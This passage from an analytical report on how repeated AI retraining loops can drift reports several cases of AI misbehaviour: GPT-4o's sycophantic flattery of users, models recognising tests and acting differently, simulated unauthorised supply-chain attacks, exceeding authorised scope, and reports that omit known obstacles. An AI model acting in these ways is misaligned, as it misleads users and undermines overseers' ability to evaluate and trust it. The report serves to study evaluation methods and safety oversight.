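A completely frozen teacher gave worse results than a slowly changing one. For a larger model, accuracy on word problems was 88.4% with the frozen teacher and 94.0% with the slow one. The frozen teacher's labels stayed about equally accurate throughout training, while the slow teacher's labels improved with the policy. By the end of a run the slow teacher hardly changes, so the loop comes close to having a fixed evaluator, whose errors can't add up from round to round. It's less clear what would happen if developers kept restarting the schedule, since each restart would let the teacher pick up the policy's new tendencies.

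He and colleagues found that training on very few questions also prevented collapse. Runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable for 600 steps, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Accuracy on separate tests improved even when nearly all of the 32 majority answers were wrong. Training on fewer questions moved the policy less, with a KL divergence of 0.057 for 32 questions and about twice that for 512. Memorising a few wrong answers seems to do much less harm than learning a shortcut that spreads to every question.

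Self-judgement is more reliable when checking an answer is easier than finding it. He and colleagues also trained models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, with each model judging whether its own attempts were correct. The accuracy of the rewards fell around step 200, as the policy found incorrect attempts that the judge accepted, but then recovered, and the policy's true accuracy kept rising. The result depended on the model's ability to follow instructions, since a version not trained to do so succeeded with only one of two judging prompts.

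### Sharing parameters between writing and judging

A loop can drift even if its labels are correct. SPARK, a training method from 2025, reuses a policy's graded attempts to teach the same model to evaluate and repair its work. Batjargal and Tomuro tried it on a 3-billion-parameter coding model in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026). Rewards depended on whether programs passed tests, so the policy couldn't gain by persuading a lenient judge.

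One version trained only on these rewards. The other also learned to choose the better of two programs and to correct failing ones. Both versions updated a single adapter, a small set of added weights that makes up about 1% of the model. After five iterations on 311 problems, the results were:

| | Test rewards only | With judging and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed during training | 67.2% | 65.7% |
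| Accuracy on HumanEval, a separate coding test | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |

The original model also scored 79.6% on HumanEval, so the combined training had moved the model about 34 times as far by KL divergence and made it slightly worse. The average length of its programs during training also fell from 185 tokens to 95, while the other version stayed near 180. The combined version's pass rate in training kept rising, reaching 69.6% after a sixth iteration, but its HumanEval score was still only 77.4%.

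Batjargal and Tomuro attribute the drift to the shared adapter. Choosing between programs requires a one-token answer, and repairing one starts from a different prompt, so training on these tasks shifts the same weights away from ordinary code writing. They suggest a separate adapter for the additional tasks but didn't test one.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. The gap of 2.6 points on HumanEval amounts to about four problems, and each version had only one run. The combined version also made more training updates, and no control run had the same number, so some of the drift may come from training longer. Repair had 20 times the weight of judging, so the experiment mainly tested repair training. Even so, the model didn't get better at repair, fixing 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end. The study shows how a loop might damage a policy through shared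 parameters, but it doesn't show that an evaluator became corrupt.

### Why a stable loop can still collapse

Against these failures stands a theorem that repeated self-rewarding is stable. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, define the reward for an answer as the logarithm of the probability that the policy would write it. With a KL penalty of weight β, an ideal update gives

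π_{t+1}(y | x) proportional to π_t(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

Likely answers become more likely. Fu and colleagues measure progress by κ, the average over prompts of 1/(probability of the policy's top answer). A policy that gives its top answer probability 1 on every prompt has κ = 1. They prove that κ approaches a stable level and that the influence of its starting value shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 + √(nc) per round, where n is the number of training examples in each round and c is defined below.

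The result requires four assumptions:

- The model can represent the ideal result of each update.
- The top answer to every prompt has a probability of at least c in every round.
- The top answer always leads the runner-up by some minimum margin.
- The KL penalty is weak, with β no larger than about 1/√n.

None of these mentions whether the answers are correct. Suppose that a policy gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, and β = 1, so that each update squares the probabilities and rescales them:

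| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Chance of the right answer | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The loop works perfectly by the theorem's measure. The theorem requires a weak penalty, which makes the model concentrate on one answer much faster. With 10,000 examples, the penalty's weight β would be about 0.01, and one ideal update would raise an answer's share of the model's outputs from 51% to 98%.

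"Contraction" also has a weaker meaning here than in the convergence theorem for retraining, where any two starting models end up at the same point, because here only κ contracts. If one policy starts with 51% probability on the right answer and another with 49%, the first converges to probability 1 on the right answer and the second to probability 1 on the wrong one. Training therefore removes the starting model's uncertainty but can preserve its top answer indefinitely.

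Even the claim that iteration rescues a poor start is weaker than it looks. In the theorem, the bound on the chance that the final policy is still unsure of its top answer is proportional to

1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2),

where κ_0 is the starting value and T is the number of rounds. Only the second term shrinks with more rounds. But c is the lowest confidence in any round, including the start, so κ_0 can't exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, and any number of additional rounds can at most halve the bound.

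The same loop can thus be stable by one measure and collapsing by another. A policy that answers 0 to every mathematics question has κ = 1, and further voting would leave it unchanged, but it is useless. The early gains are still real, because a policy whose most common answers are usually right becomes more accurate when it gives them more often. The theory cannot distinguish these cases without an outside check of correctness.

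Fu and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of the success of Yuan and colleagues' experiment, but it matches that experiment only partly. Yuan and colleagues' model graded answers against written criteria, so it could give a low grade to an answer it was very likely to write. Its judgement could therefore change which answer ranked highest, for better or worse. The analysis by He and colleagues also excludes such general self-rewarding methods, so neither the proof of stability nor the evidence of collapse applies to them directly.

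## What is known from deployed systems

Developers of commercial models retrain them repeatedly, but none seems to have published a test for compounding drift over a long series of updates. The public evidence consists of two early accounts of training loops, one well-documented failure, and the results that companies and regulators require before a release.

### Two early loops with human raters

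Anthropic's 2022 project ran iterated online RLHF for about five weeks, updating its reward models and policies roughly once a week and collecting about 22,000 comparisons of the updated policies' answers. To test whether the newer data helped, the team trained two policies, each with a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons. One reward model used only answers from the earliest models, and the other used a mixture that included answers from later ones. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This supports refreshing the data, but the experiment compared two datasets rather than successive rounds, so it gives little evidence about whether losses build up from round to round.

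Meta's 2023 technical report *Llama 2* describes five versions of a chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Raters supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta kept retraining its reward models to keep them accurate on the latest policy's answers. Up to V3, each policy learned only from the previous version's answers. The model kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and saw clear improvements.

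The decline in rhyming is the closest thing to compounding drift in either account, because the skill got worse while the measured average rose. However, Meta noticed the decline by reading outputs and gave no figures for it. A decline in one skill after three versions doesn't show that losses grow with the number of rounds.

Meta's measurements were better than most. Within each round, it used the latest reward model to choose among candidate models, and it later confirmed the major versions with human raters. It also compared every version with ChatGPT, using first its own reward model and then GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate rose over the series with both judges. That makes a large fall in average quality unlikely, but a problem with rhymes would barely change an average over many prompts.

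### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened.

Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Each one combined many small changes that the developers had tested separately. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

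As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and each of three new signals adds 0.4 points. With only one of the new signals, the answer still loses 0.6 points overall, but with all three it gains 0.2.

OpenAI's release checks didn't stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

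The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures in these tests, and the update had just added a reward based on the same kind of feedback. A model that learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the test.

One failed GPT-4o update does not demonstrate compounding. OpenAI restored more balanced answers by going back a single version, which suggests that most of the damage came from one update. Earlier updates may each have made GPT-4o slightly more flattering, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while. But the company probably had no comparable scores from those updates, because its release process did not include a sycophancy test. It has since added such tests and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

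### New tests for new models

OpenAI now tests far more kinds of behaviour before a release, but the tests keep changing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with its recent predecessors on the same tests. It also warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets have changed since.

Each card therefore reports the gain from one model to the next on its own tests. Adding up the gains from several cards would repeat the mistake of combining guarantees from different evaluators. The baseline can also change, because the older models' scores may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first released.

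Some of the tests also favour the newer model because of how they are built. OpenAI builds its hardest safety tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and its test of factual errors uses conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a mistake. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although neither is better. OpenAI acknowledges the same effect in its jailbreak tests, where attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models.

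The problem is smaller in tests based on ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so even an unchanged test can stop measuring how models behave in real use. In a similar simulation, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

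Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulations in which GPT-6 Astra was more likely than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to attack software supply chains without authorisation. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because the tests cover different behaviour. The same sequence of models can improve on one test and get worse on another.

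### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in telling users about the work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

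GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The article doesn't name the evaluations, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly whether both models took the same versions. A like-for-like comparison was at least possible, because six days earlier OpenAI had said that it had revised some of its alignment tests and rescored GPT-6 Astra on the new versions.

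A comparison with the previous version can stop a bad update, at least when the loss is large enough to notice. We can't tell from this case whether smaller losses had built up earlier. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If those rewards closely resemble the failed tests, passing the tests later will be weaker evidence about the model's behaviour than failing them was.

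OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in thezvi's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This regression is similar to one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. thezvi argues that unchanged scores mean alignment has worsened, because evaluations become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible given the rise in evaluation awareness, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

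Developers who weigh many measures when deciding whether to release a system can reasonably accept a small loss on one of them, but if the same measure slips in every release, the losses add up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stricter requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These requirements make each approval harder to get, but they would limit the total loss only if the evidence included a comparison with a fixed earlier version.

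### Medical software and its change plans

Medical software is a rare field in which a regulator sets conditions for a whole series of updates. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. According to Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the plan has three main parts:

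- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on new data, and of whether they will happen automatically
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with acceptance criteria set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, its effect on the other changes, and the cumulative impact of all of them

By the end of 2024, only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices that the FDA had authorised had such a plan.

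The manufacturer writes the cumulative assessment before the first update, so it is a forecast. The framework doesn't appear to require the manufacturer to measure later, such as after the tenth update, how far the device has fallen below the version that the FDA first authorised. The possible decline depends on the acceptance criteria in each plan. A fixed floor, such as a sensitivity of at least 85%, limits the total loss, but a rule that each update may be at most two points worse than the current version allows bio-creep, in which small losses add up over successive updates.

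The test data can also hide a decline. In the process Carvalho and colleagues outline, the manufacturer checks a retrained model on a new test set that combines old and new data. Suppose a model's accuracy on the old cases falls from 90% to 86%, while its accuracy on an equal number of new cases is 94%. The combined score is still 90%, so the model would pass even if it had got worse and the new cases were simply easier.

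Reports from hospitals are unlikely to fill the gap. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, point out that a gradual decline doesn't count as an adverse event, so the FDA's database of such events can't capture it. They also note that neither US nor EU rules specify the thresholds for acceptable performance or the measurements that should trigger a rollback. (The EU has no direct equivalent of the US plans, although its AI Act lets manufacturers document some changes in advance.)

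One proposal compares every update with fixed results from the first version. A demonstration with a sepsis prediction model tested each version on the same 4,067 patients. The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3%. A later version, retrained on deliberately altered data, reached 70.2%. That was above the absolute minimum of 66%, but it was 2.1 points below the first version, which exceeded the 1.5-point tolerance, so the system referred it for clinical review. The system approved the next version even though its sensitivity was lower still, at 69.7%. This approval seems to contradict the rule, and a fixed reference only helps if the approval software applies it every time.

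### Why observation cannot settle the question

Even with complete test results, outsiders couldn't isolate the effect of a retraining loop, because a developer may change the base model, training data, reward signals and tests between releases. If the loop lowers scores by two points per update while a better base model raises them by five, outsiders see only a three-point gain.

The way people use a model also changes. OpenAI observed in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. The same amount of flattery could then do more harm, even if the model hadn't changed.

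Known failures are a biased sample because sudden changes are easier to notice than gradual ones. Users can notice a sudden change within days, as they did with GPT-4o, but a slow decline gives them no clearly different earlier version to compare against. The absence of a documented case is therefore weak evidence that compounding drift is rare.

A developer could test for it directly by running its old versions again, but public reports rarely go back more than one or two models. The test would require these records:

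- a frozen copy of every released policy and every evaluator, including system prompts and other settings
- the training data for each evaluator, with a note of which policy wrote each output and who or what labelled it
- a set of prompts that nobody uses for training or for choosing between candidates, with answers from every version
- outside labels for those answers, from raters who don't know which version wrote them
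- the scores of all saved policies under all saved evaluators
- the result, tolerance and decision for every approval test, including those for rejected candidates
- at least one comparison run that starts from the same base model but uses a frozen evaluator or only outside labels

The comparison run is probably the most expensive item, because it requires training a model that the developer may never release. It is also the only item that separates the effect of the loop from everything else that changed. The ratings cost less, because detecting a loss that has built up over several updates takes far fewer of them than detecting the loss from a single update.
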